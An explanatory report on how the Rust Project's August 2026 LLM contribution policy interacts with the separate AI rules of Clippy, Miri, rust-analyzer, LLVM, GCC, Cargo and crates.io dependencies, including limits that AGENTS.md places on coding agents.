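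Outbound syncs often carry compiler contributors' work this way. The Rust Project's commit log for Clippy shows one from October 2026 that included changes from several compiler PRs. One PR concerned a new way to write function arguments, and another changed how the compiler processes the annotations that turn lints on and off. Reviewers had approved both under the main repository's procedures before the changes reached Clippy's. Nothing in the log suggests that an LLM wrote any of this code, but LLM-created code would have followed the same route.

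### Stricter limits for AI agents

AGENTS.md, the file of rules for coding agents in Rust's main repository, covers external code first. An agent must find out who maintains a subtree, a submodule or anything in the tools directory before changing it. If the code is maintained in another repository, the agent may not edit it in the main repository and must send the user to the right place instead.

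If the user says that a bug is in Clippy, for example, the agent should direct them to Clippy's repository without investigating the bug or asking who will review the fix. The user can't get around the ban by naming a reviewer, running tests or promising to edit the result, and the agent may not offer the same work as a "draft" or a "template". It may still explain the code or suggest solutions for the user to write from scratch. It may update the reference that connects an external project to the main repository only if the user explicitly asks.

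People have more freedom than agents to change subtrees in the main repository. The Rust Project's *Contributing to Rust* requires people to send submodule changes to the submodule's repository, but it only states a preference for sending subtree changes to the subtree's repository, unless they have to be made in the main one. The agents' version bans subtree changes in the main repository, with no exception for a compiler change that breaks a subtree.

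In the Miri example, a person should therefore repair Miri in the same PR, but an agent may not. Even if an agent were allowed to write the compiler change, it would have to stop at Miri's files, and the contributor would have to make the dozen repairs by hand or with an ordinary search-and-replace tool. The agent probably couldn't run such a tool on Miri's files either, because its instructions recommend these tools for mass changes only after it has passed the check on external code.

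This rule avoids much of the uncertainty in the policy. If agents never edit the copies, people who use agents have to make their changes in the subproject's repository, where it is clear whose rules apply. However, contributors then have to do some tedious, repetitive repairs by hand that an agent could easily do.

The rule also has a large gap, because by its own terms AGENTS.md cannot create obligations for people. Someone who asks a chatbot for the repairs and pastes them into Miri's files breaks no rule in AGENTS.md and, on the best reading of the scope clause, does not break the August policy either. The files end up with the same LLM-created code as if a coding agent had made the repairs. AGENTS.md can prevent this only when the contributor uses a program that reads the file and follows its instructions.

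### Subtrees with no known AI rule

Clippy, Miri and rust-analyzer have written AI rules. It is not clear whether the other subtrees do. rustfmt's sync procedure contains no AI rule, but a technical document is an unlikely place for one. In February 2026, the Rust Project's *WIP libgccjit codegen backend for rust* listed no separate AI policy file in the main directory of the GCC code generator's repository, though the contributing guide could contain a rule. Neither the August policy nor Nelson's announcement mentions a rule for stdarch, compiler-builtins, portable-simd or Cranelift, but one may still exist.

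If these projects have no rules of their own, the August policy still doesn't apply to them. Someone could send LLM-created code to stdarch without that policy requiring them to disclose it, and an inbound sync could later copy the code into the standard library. stdarch's maintainers would still review the code, and could ask how the author produced it or reject it for any of the usual reasons.

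One of the original arguments for separate rules was that Clippy doesn't need to meet the compiler's standard of correctness. That argument doesn't apply to the subtrees that are part of the standard library. A mistake in compiler-builtins could make a correct program calculate the wrong answer. If the same code were directly in the main repository, much of it would probably fail the "non-critical" condition. The other argument for leaving out subtrees was that they weren't receiving as many low-effort PRs. That may well be true of stdarch and compiler-builtins, but it doesn't affect how much harm a bad change could do.

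The code generators are somewhere in between. A mistake in one can also make a correct program misbehave, but only for people who choose that generator over the usual one, LLVM. Users have to install Cranelift separately, and it comes with nightly builds, according to the Rust Project's *Cranelift codegen backend for rust*.

### The guide that contains the LLM advice

The compiler development guide is the only documentation subtree. It contains the advice for people who write or review LLM-created code, including the Rust Project's examples of good and bad disclosures. The August policy does not cover changes to the guide because it is a subtree, and it has no known AI rule of its own.

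The policy bans LLM-created documentation in the main repository, but read literally, it would let somebody have an LLM draft a new page of the guide, even one about how to use LLMs. The ban similarly wouldn't cover the policy's own text, because that text is part of Rust Forge, which has its own repository.

Compiler changes often need a matching change to the guide, and contributors may put both in one PR, creating another mixed PR. Contributors would have to write a source comment explaining the new code themselves, but an LLM could write the same explanation in the guide. An agent that follows AGENTS.md could write neither, because the file bans it from writing nontrivial source comments and from editing external projects.

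## The AI rules of Clippy, Miri and rust-analyzer

At least three of the ten subtrees have written AI rules, and the rules differ widely. Clippy's team, which maintains a collection of extra lints, has adopted the main repository's policy. The maintainers of Miri, which detects undefined behaviour, reject most LLM-created submissions. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, which provides code editors with features such as completion, accept AI-written code, even from strangers, if the submitter understands it.

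### Which rules came before the August policy

When Nelson announced the August policy, other Rust teams, including rust-analyzer's maintainers, had already published LLM policies. rust-analyzer's *Changelog #307* (2025), dated 22 December, lists a new section called "Use of AI tools" in the project's developer documentation. By mid-June 2026, rust-analyzer also had a separate policy file, which its maintainers had adapted from the AI policy of uv, a Python package manager.

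They have since added to that file. The 6 July release notes (rust-analyzer, 2026) list a ban on AI for certain beginners' issues, a month before the August policy. The 31 August release notes (rust-analyzer, 2026) list a requirement to refer to the compiler's code when AI has helped with some kinds of change. This second rule came after the August policy, but the maintainers give a technical reason for it and don't mention the policy.

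Clippy's rule responds directly to the August policy, since it explains how to read particular terms in it. The exact date Clippy adopted the rule is not established. Miri's rule is also undated and doesn't refer to the August policy, so it could be older or newer. The two rules share one idea, that somebody must agree beforehand to review LLM-created code, but either team could have taken it from the other.

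### Clippy's reading of the August policy

Clippy's *LLM Usage* is short because it adopts the August policy by reference, including the five conditions for LLM-created code. Contributors should read "rust-lang/rust" as "rust-lang/rust-clippy" and ignore anything that applies only to the compiler or the language.

For Clippy, "the ratifying teams" means the Clippy team, so the policy applies to a team that was not one of the five that ratified it. The August policy also lets the ratifying teams change its rules. If the substitution applies throughout the policy, the Clippy team can change the rules for Clippy by itself. But the team intends to stay aligned with the main repository, and a change for Clippy alone would end that. The substitution probably only determines who must follow the policy, while the five teams still write it.

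"Diagnostics" generally means all of Clippy's user-facing output. Someone who adds a lint must write its warning and any advice themselves, but an LLM may help with the logic that finds the mistake. It is unclear whether an LLM may choose the lint's name. The August policy exempts the names of compiler lints, but Clippy's contributors are supposed to ignore the compiler-specific parts, and a lint's name appears in Clippy's output. Read literally, the rules require a person to choose the name, though the team may well have meant to treat names the same way in both repositories.

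The Clippy team has not yet settled what "critical" means. It plans to define critical areas more precisely over time and expects to adopt whatever tools the main repository uses to mark them. The main repository's test is whether a change might damage soundness, which doesn't suit Clippy well. Read literally, almost all of Clippy would count as non-critical under that test, because Clippy doesn't produce the finished program and a bad lint can usually do harm only if a programmer follows its advice. The team might instead protect, for example, the lints whose suggested replacement code could change what a program does.

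The Clippy team will interpret the policy in doubtful cases "until the policy itself is updated to include Clippy", so the team seems to expect that the main policy will one day cover Clippy directly.

Some of the procedures are also hard to transfer. With the names substituted, the Rust Project's limit on the share of LLM-created PRs applies to Clippy's PRs alone, so a few prolific contributors could reach it more easily and stop all LLM-created PRs from merging for at least ten days. Under the policy, every LLM-created PR is also posted to a private chat channel where members of the rust-lang organisation discuss the experiment's progress. It's unclear whether Clippy's LLM-created PRs should go there too.

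Lying to Clippy's reviewers about using an LLM violates the Code of Conduct, just as it does in the main repository. Miri's and rust-analyzer's AI rules contain no equivalent rule.

### What automatic updating gains and gives up

Clippy's team adopted the August policy, including any future versions. If the five ratifying teams add a rule, it applies in Clippy immediately, without a vote by Clippy's team or an edit to Clippy's page.

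The shared rules mainly help people who work on both Clippy and the compiler, often in the same PR. The August policy exempts the copy of Clippy in the main repository. Clippy's page substitutes the repository names and, read literally, covers only Clippy's own repository, so possibly neither text applies to an edit in the copy. But both contain the same rules, so a contributor who follows them throughout a mixed PR is safe whichever one applies.

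Automatic updating also means the Clippy team gets any improvements to the main repository's policy without repeating the debate over it. The main repository's teams needed almost four months to agree on that policy, and they treat its rules for LLM-created code as an experiment, so they will probably change them.

In return, Clippy's team gives up its formal say over those changes. Only the five teams vote on a major amendment, and a Clippy maintainer who belongs to none of them can't block it. If the five teams decided that the experiment had failed and banned LLM-created code, the ban might be sensible for a compiler but too strict for a collection of lints. The August policy left the Clippy team free to write its own rules, but the team chose the compiler's.

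Clippy's team adopted the whole August policy, including the clause that gives precedence to a project-wide LLM committee. As far as is known, no such committee exists yet, but the team may already have accepted its authority. The committee could therefore replace Clippy's rule even if the Leadership Council never explicitly gave it power over Clippy. It is less clear whether Clippy would keep the last version of the policy or have no AI rule at all if the five teams dissolved it.

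Automatic updating also makes it harder to find out which rules applied to an old PR. The history of Clippy's page doesn't show when the August policy changed, so you would have to compare the PR's date with the policy's history on Rust Forge.

Clippy's team can leave the arrangement at any time by editing its own page, which describes alignment only as an "intention". The main risk is therefore that a change takes effect before Clippy's maintainers notice it or have time to object.

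### Miri's ban and its exceptions

Miri's *Contribution Guide* allows any private use of an LLM, meaning any use where the output is not part of what the contributor submits. Contributors may not use an LLM to generate code, documentation or other text that they post in a PR or an issue, with three exceptions:

- They may use machine translation. The maintainers recommend tools such as DeepL over general-purpose LLMs, because they are less likely to change the meaning.
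- They may include an LLM-generated section in an issue if they clearly separate it. They must personally write and verify the rest, which has to stand on its own.
- They may submit LLM-generated code if a Miri maintainer has already agreed to mentor them, and that maintainer reviews it. The PR must disclose the LLM-generated code and name the mentor, and the contributor must personally write and verify the description.

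The maintainers give a reason only for their advice on translation, but the mentoring rule fits how they already handle large contributions. They ask people to talk to them before writing much code, then to agree on a goal and a design before finishing the work. An LLM can produce a large change before that conversation happens, which is probably part of why the maintainers want to be asked first.

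The arrangement resembles the main repository's "pre-arranged" condition, except that the agreement in Miri is to mentor a person rather than to review an LLM-created PR. Mentoring sounds like a longer commitment, and one agreement might cover several PRs. Once a maintainer has agreed to mentor, Miri's written rule is less strict than the August policy. It doesn't exclude critical code, set a higher standard for tests or limit the share of LLM-created PRs. The mentor has to judge what is suitable, so the quality of the result depends heavily on how much attention the mentor can give.

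Miri's rule is stricter than the August policy about small changes because it has no exception for trivial ones. Read literally, it bans an LLM-generated typo fix unless the contributor has a mentor. Changing one compiler function can require a dozen identical repairs to Miri, and the rule would also ban LLM-generated versions of those, so it matters which rule applies to Miri's files in the main repository.

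Miri's guide suggests that its AI rule covers Miri's code wherever somebody changes it. The rule is near the top of the guide and concerns what people "submit to Miri". The same guide tells people whose work also requires compiler changes to edit the copy of Miri in the main repository, and a maintainer eventually syncs their changes back. However, "Miri" could mean only the separate repository, and the guide doesn't settle the question.

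Unlike the August policy, Miri's rule doesn't define its term for LLM output, "LLM-generated". A contributor who has rewritten nearly every line could therefore argue that the submission no longer contains LLM output. Contributors who are unsure can ask the maintainers on Zulip.

### rust-analyzer's requirement to understand the work

rust-analyzer's maintainers don't ask contributors to find a reviewer or a mentor first. Under the policy of rust-analyzer, contributors are responsible for the code they publish, and the maintainers for the code they merge and release. Anyone may use AI tools to write code, but a person must understand the work and be able to explain it in their own words, both in the PR description and in answers to questions.

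The maintainers don't allow autonomous agents to open PRs or issues, and they close any PR they believe an agent created. They say their projects are "foundational" and therefore need a person who understands what the AI has produced. This requirement addresses one of Nelson's complaints about the main repository, that there may be nobody behind a polished PR. But it doesn't address the shortage of reviewers, because people who understand their AI-written PRs can still submit more of them than the maintainers have time to review.

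Contributors also may not use AI to write comments to the maintainers, who may hide any that they believe are AI-generated. Contributors can quote a short piece of AI output in a marked block if they explain why it is relevant. People who aren't native English speakers may use AI to edit their comments, but the result should still reflect their own voice and ideas.

It is unclear whether contributors must disclose AI-written code. The policy clearly requires disclosure for quoted AI output, but it "kindly" asks contributors to disclose their use of AI tools, which sounds voluntary. However, rust-analyzer's instructions for AI tools require the contributor to "disclose AI use as required by the policy".

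The same instructions show that the maintainers expect AI tools to write code. For example, they tell a tool to reproduce a bug with a small test before fixing it and to avoid adding new packages without a good reason. A coding agent may therefore write a fix in rust-analyzer's own repository, but the main repository's AGENTS.md would require it to refuse to write the same fix in the copy there.

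### What the maintainers added to uv's text

The text that rust-analyzer originally adapted from uv contains the general rules: responsibility, understanding, human-written comments and no autonomous agents. It requires disclosure of quoted AI output but not of AI-written code. The maintainers then made three additions.

The rule for beginners' issues came first, in early July. One revision of rust-analyzer's *AI POLICY* contains that rule but no request to disclose AI tools. A later revision includes the request but not the citation rule, which the maintainers added by the end of August. The request therefore dates from July or August, but it isn't clear whether it came before or after the August policy. The maintainers also now describe their text as "inspired by" uv's policy instead of "adapted from" it.

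The beginners' rule covers issues with two labels, "E-easy" and "E-has-instructions". Contributors may use AI to understand the code for these issues, but not to write any of the fix. rust-analyzer's maintainers say that writing instructions for an easy issue usually takes them longer than fixing it. They write the instructions anyway so that newcomers can learn how the code works, and they think that having AI write the code "annihilates this benefit".

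The Rust Project's guide for authors gives similar advice for the main repository. It tells people not to use an LLM for any E-easy issue, with or without instructions, and to ask before starting on an "E-mentor" issue, since the mentor may not want to work with LLM-generated code. This guidance accompanies the main repository's policy, while rust-analyzer's narrower version is part of its policy. Clippy's page also sends contributors to the compiler development guide for suggestions. Miri has labels for beginners' issues too, but its general ban covers them.

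The other new rule covers what the maintainers call "analysis", the part of rust-analyzer that works out what Rust code means. It includes type inference (working out types the programmer didn't specify), name resolution (finding what a name refers to) and macro expansion (producing the code that a shorthand stands for). A contributor who uses AI on a change to analysis must cite the part of the compiler that justifies the change and explain how the change follows from the compiler's code, unless that connection is immediately clear.

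The maintainers' reason is that rust-analyzer has to agree with the compiler. If it infers a different type, it may report an error in correct code or miss one in code that won't compile. The maintainers consider it almost impossible to get analysis fully right while doing things differently from the compiler, and don't want people to guess at a fix without reading the compiler's code.

The rust-analyzer release notes of 31 August include both kinds of change. One fix corrected how the tool infers a type in a certain kind of array expression, and the new rule would require a citation if AI had helped with it. Another change made the "Extract variable" command available in more places, and would not need a citation because it is an editing feature. Nothing in the notes suggests that AI helped with either change.

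This rule also covers private use, which the August policy and Miri's rule don't. If someone asks an LLM what is causing a bug in type inference and then writes the whole fix by hand, rust-analyzer's maintainers still require a citation. This is strict but makes sense given their reason. If the LLM explains the bug incorrectly, the person can write a fix that is just as wrong as one the LLM wrote.

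The citation also helps a reviewer more than disclosure alone, because the reviewer can compare the cited compiler code with the change. Someone still has to check the connection between them, because an LLM could cite real compiler code and invent a plausible but false link to the fix. The maintainers' argument applies equally to people who don't use AI, since they can guess wrongly too, but the policy doesn't require a citation from them.

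### Two submissions under the four rules

Suppose a newcomer who has never spoken to any of the maintainers opens a PR with a 40-line bug fix written by an LLM. Someone else submits an LLM-written documentation comment, a note in the source code that explains what a function does and that rustdoc can turn into a web page.

| Rule | Newcomer's 40-line bug fix | Documentation comment |
|---|---|---|
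| Main repository | No. The newcomer must first find a reviewer, then meet the other four conditions and disclose the LLM's role. | No, unless the change is trivial. |
| Clippy | No, for the same reason. Ambiguous: which fixes would be "critical". | No, unless the change is trivial. |
| Miri | No. A maintainer must first agree to mentor the newcomer. | No. Ambiguous: whether a mentor can allow it. |
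| rust-analyzer | Yes, if the newcomer understands the fix and can explain it. Not for an easy issue with instructions. A fix to analysis needs a citation. Ambiguous: whether disclosure is compulsory. | Probably yes, if the contributor understands it. Ambiguous: what "comments" means. |

The newcomer can still get the fix into the main repository without rewriting it. The Rust Project's policy lets authors start work before they find a reviewer, and suggests they keep the code in their own copy of the repository and post a link on Zulip. The newcomer can do the same in Clippy. In Miri, they would have to persuade a maintainer to become their mentor, which is a bigger favour to ask of a stranger than a single review.

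rust-analyzer is the only one of the four projects where the newcomer could open the PR straight away. But newcomers often look for easy issues with instructions, and those are the ones where AI may not write the code. An experienced contributor who works on harder issues would rarely run into that ban.

The main repository and Clippy have stricter rules for prose than for code. Under certain conditions, a contributor may submit 40 lines of LLM-created code, but must personally write even a two-line documentation comment explaining it rather than edit one the LLM wrote.

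Miri's ban covers "code, documentation, or text", but its mentoring exception mentions only "LLM-generated code". Read literally, the exception leaves LLM-generated documentation banned even with a mentor. However, documentation comments are part of source files, so a mentor who has agreed to review LLM-generated code may reasonably think this includes its comments.

rust-analyzer's policy has no rule about documentation. It bans AI-generated comments "when communicating with maintainers", which most naturally means messages on GitHub. A comment in the source code is for anyone who reads the code later, so the ban probably doesn't apply. On an easy issue with instructions, it's also unclear whether a documentation comment counts as "code" that AI may not write.

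### When maintainers suspect an LLM

The rules also differ in how maintainers can respond to suspected LLM use. The August policy, which Clippy follows, favors private reports to the moderators over public accusations. The compiler development guide, rustc-dev-guide, lets reviewers close a PR without asking anyone if it is "obviously" LLM-created and doesn't disclose it. Miri's rule doesn't include a procedure.

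rust-analyzer's maintainers can hide comments and close PRs on the strength of what they believe. This is quick and needs no moderation team, but it carries a risk for people who write in a second language. The policy lets them edit their comments with AI, and an edited comment may look exactly like an AI-generated one. The maintainers' advice for translation avoids much of this problem: write in your native language and put the AI translation in a quote block, where everyone can see which words are yours.

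## Submodules: Cargo, LLVM and other linked repositories

It is clearer whose AI rule applies to a submodule than to a subtree, because the main repository has no copy of the submodule's code to edit. It stores only the address of another repository and the identifier of one commit there. Cargo and LLVM are both submodules.

### What happens when the link moves

The Rust Project's *Using Git* explains that a submodule stays on the same commit until somebody changes the link. If Cargo's maintainers merge fifty PRs, the main repository keeps using the old Cargo until another PR points the link at a newer commit. The reviewer of that PR sees one changed line, the commit identifier, however much code it brings in, and has to go to Cargo's repository to read the rest. By contrast, a PR that syncs Clippy into the main repository includes the changed files, though it may be too long to read closely.

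A one-line change is also easy to make by accident. Git can list Cargo's directory as modified, with the note "new commits", even when the contributor hasn't edited it. Contributors who then add all their changes at once include the moved link in their PR, which could return Cargo to an older version. Beránek and Jung call this a relatively common mistake. People usually notice it when a bot comments that their PR has modified Cargo.

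Because Cargo has its own repository, a change to both the compiler and Cargo takes three merges: the compiler change, the matching Cargo change and the PR that points the link to the new Cargo commit. A PR can change only one repository, and the link has to point to a commit that already exists. If the change affects an experimental compiler option, for example, Cargo's maintainers can keep Cargo working throughout by first merging a version that supports both the old and new options, where that is possible.

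The extra work has the advantage of keeping the LLM rules for each repository separate. The August policy covers the compiler change, and Cargo's maintainers decide what to accept in theirs. The third PR contains only a new identifier, which can be written only one way, so it would count as trivial. Its author still has to write the description personally, but the policy doesn't cover the Cargo code that the identifier refers to.

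### Which repositories the main one links to

The Rust Project's *.gitmodules* file, which lists the submodules, had twelve entries on 30 August 2026. Six are software:

| Submodule | Purpose | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Downloads packages and builds programs | Installed with Rust |
| LLVM | Optimises programs and produces machine code | Inside the compiler |
| backtrace | Lists the function calls that led to an error | Inside the standard library |
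| GCC | Does the same job as LLVM | With the GCC code generator |
| Enzyme | Calculates derivatives of functions automatically | In an experimental compiler feature |
| rustc-perf | Measures the compiler's speed | In development of the compiler |

The other six are books: *The Rust Programming Language* (usually called the Book), the Reference, the Rustonomicon, *Rust by Example*, the Edition Guide and the Embedded Rust book. Programmers can install copies to read offline, but no program depends on them. The Rust Project lets a book stay "broken" (it doesn't build or its tests fail) during development, but the book's maintainers have to repair it before a beta or stable release. The tests can catch a code example that no longer compiles, but not a wrong explanation.

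The list changes from time to time. According to the file's history, the Rust Project added GCC in September 2024 and removed the compiler development guide, now a subtree, in January 2025. In April 2025, it changed the Enzyme link from the Enzyme developers' own repository to a copy under rust-lang.

Rust's rule of thumb is to use submodules for tools that are independent of the compiler. LLVM is independent in that it doesn't need Rust's compiler and rarely breaks when that compiler changes. But the compiler relies heavily on LLVM, so a tool's independence from the compiler doesn't indicate how much harm a mistake in its code could do.

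### LLVM's policy

*[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* proposed an AI policy for LLVM to help maintainers refuse the unwanted AI-generated content that had reached the project during 2025. The adopted text lists a draft Rust policy on "burdensome" PRs among its influences. jyn514 later listed LLVM's policy as a precedent for Rust's, grouping it with policies that allow AI under human supervision.

The policy LLVM published with version 23.1, the version Rust linked to in August, lets contributors use any tool if there is a "human in the loop". They must read and review everything an LLM has generated before asking anyone else to review it. They count as the author, are accountable for the whole contribution and must be able to answer questions about it. Newcomers should start with small changes they can fully understand. The same rules cover code, design proposals, bug reports and comments.

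Contributors don't have to find a reviewer first, and the policy doesn't put any part of LLVM's code off limits. They may also submit LLM-generated documentation if they have checked and edited it, which the August policy forbids in Rust's main repository.

LLVM bans agents that act without human approval and review tools that post comments nobody has checked. Contributors also may not use AI to fix a "good first issue", because those issues exist for newcomers to learn from. LLVM's project council has approved one exception to the policy, a bot that uses LLMs to help maintain the files for the Bazel build tool. The exception is fairly new, since the policy's February 2026 text doesn't include it.

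Most of these rules are meant to protect reviewers' time, which was also one of Nelson's reasons for a Rust policy. LLVM's "golden rule" is that a contribution must be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. If a PR seems to break the policy, maintainers can reply with a standard request for more justification and label the PR "extractive". If it doesn't improve, they can ask moderators to lock the conversation.

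Contributors should also label work that contains "substantial amounts" of generated content, either in the PR description or with a line in the commit message that begins "Assisted-by:". LLVM's stated purpose for the labels is to help reviewers, "not to track which parts of LLVM are generated". The policy also doesn't define "substantial", and a label in a PR description is not part of the code's history, so Rust's developers can't rely on the labels to find out how much of the linked code an LLM created.

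### LLVM and the soundness condition

In Rust's main repository, an LLM-created change must be extremely unlikely to damage soundness. LLVM has no equivalent condition, although its code can do the same damage. For example, an LLVM optimisation might remove a check that seems unnecessary. If the check was needed, a program may read memory it shouldn't, even though the programmer wrote only safe Rust and Rust's own part of the compiler handled it correctly. A newcomer may submit such an LLM-created optimisation to LLVM after reviewing it, but an equivalent change to Rust's compiler would almost certainly fail the "non-critical" condition.

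The Rust Project's *Updating LLVM* warns that older LLVM versions often lack fixes for miscompilations, where a compiler turns correct code into a program that does the wrong thing, and that using these versions increases the risk of soundness bugs.

LLVM's maintainers review the code, and one of the examples of a good contribution in LLVM's policy is a PR with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning. Such a proof is better evidence of correctness than knowing whether a person or an LLM wrote the change. But the policy doesn't require one, so catching mistakes depends largely on how well people can spot them by reading the code. The Rust Project is pessimistic about this because, it says, LLMs are very good at producing plausible code and soundness is hard to test, and both reasons apply just as much to LLVM.

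Rust's teams could keep new LLM-created code out by leaving the submodule at an old version of LLVM. But they would also miss fixes for known miscompilations, which seems a bad trade unless they had evidence that LLM-created changes were making LLVM worse.

### What Rust's own copy of LLVM adds

The LLVM submodule links to a fork, a separate copy of LLVM that the Rust Project controls. Rust could set its own AI rule there, but the rule would affect very little code. The fork accepts only changes that LLVM has already merged and workarounds for problems building LLVM on Rust's test systems. The one exception is an old patch to support SGX, Intel's technology for isolating sensitive code and data in memory. *Rust's fork of LLVM*, a Rust Project document, tells contributors to send patches to LLVM first by default.

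A fix for a miscompilation therefore goes through several repositories and branches. Somebody merges it into LLVM's development branch, and LLVM's maintainers approve a copy for the current release branch. A Rust contributor then merges that branch into Rust's fork and opens another PR to update the link in the main repository. LLVM's reviewers examine the fix as new code, under LLVM's AI policy. The later reviews mostly concern whether Rust should take a fix that already exists. LLVM supports each release for only two to three months after it comes out. After that, Rust contributors copy fixes into the fork themselves.

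A new major version of LLVM brings in far more code at once. Rust takes it from a release branch, never from the development branch, which gives people more time to find mistakes. Contributors are also supposed to test it on several platforms, because LLVM often has at least one bug on the less common ones.

These updates usually require changes to llvm-wrapper, the code that connects Rust's compiler to LLVM. The August policy covers llvm-wrapper because it is part of the main repository. One PR can bring in months of work that LLVM accepted under its own rule, but any LLM-created code it adds to the wrapper, even a few lines, must meet all five of Rust's conditions.

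### GCC's stricter rule

The GCC submodule contains the GNU Compiler Collection, a compiler for C and other languages. It is separate from Rust's GCC code generator, which is a subtree. Like the LLVM submodule, the GCC submodule links to a copy under rust-lang, but GCC's developers have chosen a much stricter AI rule than LLVM's.

GCC's steering committee approved a working group on AI policy, led by Jonathan Wakely, on 24 April 2026. On 29 July the committee announced the resulting policy, which It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* describes as leaning towards the "stricter camp". Under GCC's *AI Policy*, maintainers decline any "legally significant" contribution that includes LLM-generated content or derives from it. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) traces the term to the GNU project's guidelines for maintainers, where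 it means roughly 15 lines or more, the length at which copyright starts to matter.

GCC's policy doesn't state the reason for the ban. unclestephen (2026), in the Russian news report *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями*, infers from the wording that GCC is mainly worried about where code comes from and whether it can lawfully distribute it, rather than only about the code's quality. The other provisions fit that reading. For example, only a person may sign the certificate stating that a contributor has the right to submit the code.

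Maintainers may accept shorter LLM-generated changes and tests of any length. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* links the exception for tests to the fact that a bad test can be removed. That makes sense, since other parts of the compiler don't usually depend on a test. Any contribution with LLM-generated content needs an "Assisted-by:" line in its commit message, and the submitter must understand the contribution. People may still use LLMs for research, debugging, finding bugs and help with reviews if the output doesn't end up in the contribution.

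GCC's rule would keep out much more LLM-created code than LLVM's, but it is a poor substitute for a soundness rule because it is based on length. GCC's maintainers may accept a five-line LLM-created change to an optimisation, even though such a change can break correct programs. In Rust's main repository, the same change would normally fail the "non-critical" condition. However, the August policy could allow 200 lines of LLM-created code in a program that checks documentation links, while GCC would refuse a contribution of that length to a similar tool.

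Rust and LLVM handle copyright differently. jyn514 ruled the subject off topic when proposing Rust's policy, and reported that US lawyers had initially confirmed that LLM output probably causes no problems under US law. The Rust Project still had to check with lawyers in the EU and elsewhere. LLVM makes contributors responsible for ensuring that they have the right to submit their code and that an AI tool hasn't reproduced someone else's.

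GCC has an exemption much like Rust's. Its policy doesn't cover code imported from other projects, such as libsanitizer, a library for detecting memory errors and similar bugs. libsanitizer comes from LLVM, so it could bring LLM-created code into GCC that maintainers would have to refuse if a contributor submitted it directly. GCC plans to review the policy by the start of 2027.

### Cargo and the books

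Cargo has no known AI rule, but its team restricts contributions of every kind. According to a March 2026 copy of the Rust Project's *Introduction* to contributing to Cargo, the team had too little review time to accept new features or major changes. It would review only work on issues it had marked as accepted, and it encouraged people to discuss a design before writing code.

These limits have part of the effect of the August policy's "pre-arranged" condition, because people can't expect a review of a large change that nobody asked for. But they don't help a reviewer find out how somebody produced the code. If a newcomer has an LLM write both the fix for an accepted bug and the PR description, no known rule requires them to disclose it. One team member other than the author can usually approve a small fix, but an AI rule would probably need the whole team's consensus, because that is how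 the team makes significant changes to its processes.

If Cargo's team wanted a rule, it couldn't copy the August policy's soundness condition as it stands. Read literally, that condition would class some of Cargo's most sensitive code as non-critical. Cargo decides which versions of packages to download, and it runs some of their code while building a program. A mistake could make it use the wrong package without breaking any of the compiler's guarantees about safe Rust.

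The Book and the Reference have no known AI rules either. The August policy exempts language documentation separately from submodules, so moving these books into the main repository wouldn't necessarily bring them under it. The documentation exemption matters more for the Rustonomicon, which teaches unsafe Rust, where programmers must ensure memory safety that the compiler can't check. The August policy would let an LLM write a chapter that standard library contributors learn from, even though they must write the safety comments for their unsafe code themselves. Readers could repeat a mistake from that chapter in their own code.

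traviscross (2026), in *Add contribution policy for AI-generated work*, proposed RFC 3950, which would have given Cargo and the books a minimum rule, but it closed without being merged. The first version of RFC 3959 would have left out the Embedded Rust book, which belongs to a separate organisation called rust-embedded.

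## Packages from crates.io, and the rules of the registry's own team

For a crates.io dependency, the main repository contains only the package's name, version and checksum, not its code. The Rust Project generally uses the registry for libraries that other programmers might also find useful.

### How a package gets into the build

Each part of Rust has a file called Cargo.toml that lists the packages it needs and the requested version of each. An April 2026 copy of the standard library's file lists version 0.16.1 of hashbrown, which stores data in hash tables, and version 0.2.183 of libc, which gives Rust code access to the operating system's C functions. Cargo treats each request as a range. For hashbrown, it accepts 0.16.1 or any later version below 0.17.0, because when a package's version starts with zero, developers raise the second number to signal an incompatible change.

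Cargo then chooses a version of every package, including the packages that those packages need. It records each exact version in a lock file, Cargo.lock, with a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. Cargo compares every download with its checksum and stops if they don't match, so two people who build the same commit of Rust get identical packages. The maintainers of hashbrown can publish a new version at any time, but Rust keeps using the old one until somebody merges a PR that changes the lock file. The checksum shows that a file is the one Rust's developers chose, but not how anyone wrote it.

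Some packages are included because a submodule needs them. The standard library's file lists cfg-if, a small package for writing code that differs between platforms, with a comment that the standard library no longer uses it directly but backtrace does. The backtrace submodule also needs packages for reading compiled files and decompressing data, so this feature depends on both a linked repository and the registry.

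A new package must also pass tidy, the program that checks the main repository for style and other problems. To make the compiler depend on a new package, contributors must add it to tidy's list of permitted ones, according to the Rust Project's *crates.io dependencies*. The Rust Project's *Constant PERMITTED_RUSTC_DEPENDENCIES* describes the list as a "speed-bump" and asks people to check with the compiler team before adding to it. The list contains names without versions, so later versions of a listed package need no new entry. tidy also checks licences. A 2025 copy of its code from the Rust Project allows some exceptions for tools but none for packages in the standard library.

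In August 2025, the Rust Project's guide described vetting new packages as a case-by-case decision during code review, with no official policy. The current guide links to the Rust Project's *Third-party and Out-of-tree Crates Policy*, which adds little about outside packages. Under that policy, packages should be well maintained, anyone who wants to add one should consult the compiler team, and a team member should become one of the package's maintainers where possible. Nobody is required to check whether the package's maintainers accept LLM-created code.

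### How two bug fixes in hashbrown reached Rust

hashbrown has supplied the standard library's HashMap since Rust 1.36, according to the package's own description, *hashbrown*. A hash map stores values under keys, such as phone numbers under names. It finds each value by calculating a number, called a hash, from the key.

hashbrown's maintainers released version 0.17.0 on 6 April 2026. Its changelog, which GitHub's *Update hashbrown requirement from 0.11.0 to 0.17.1* (2026) reproduces, includes a fix for potential undefined behaviour in the code that creates a table of a given size. It also includes a fix for a map that could report the wrong length after a panic, which is how a Rust program stops when something goes wrong.

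The second bug needed an unusual sequence of events. Programmers can supply their own code for calculating hashes, and hashbrown calls it when rearranging a table to reclaim the space left by deleted entries. If that code panicked during the rearrangement, and the program caught the panic and carried on, the map kept its old length, but lookups no longer found the original keys and going through the entries produced repeated garbage.

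docs.rs' *hashbrown 0.17.0* includes a test for this. It fills a map with 224 entries, deletes 113 and asks for room for one more, which forces hashbrown to rearrange the table. The test repeats this 111 times, making the panic happen at a different point each time. It then checks that every remaining key can be found and looks for duplicates among the first few entries. Under Miri, it tries only three of those points. A reviewer could easily read the old code without noticing the problem, since each step makes sense unless something interrupts it. The main repository's advice for reviewers warns against putting LLM-created code in exactly this kind of place.

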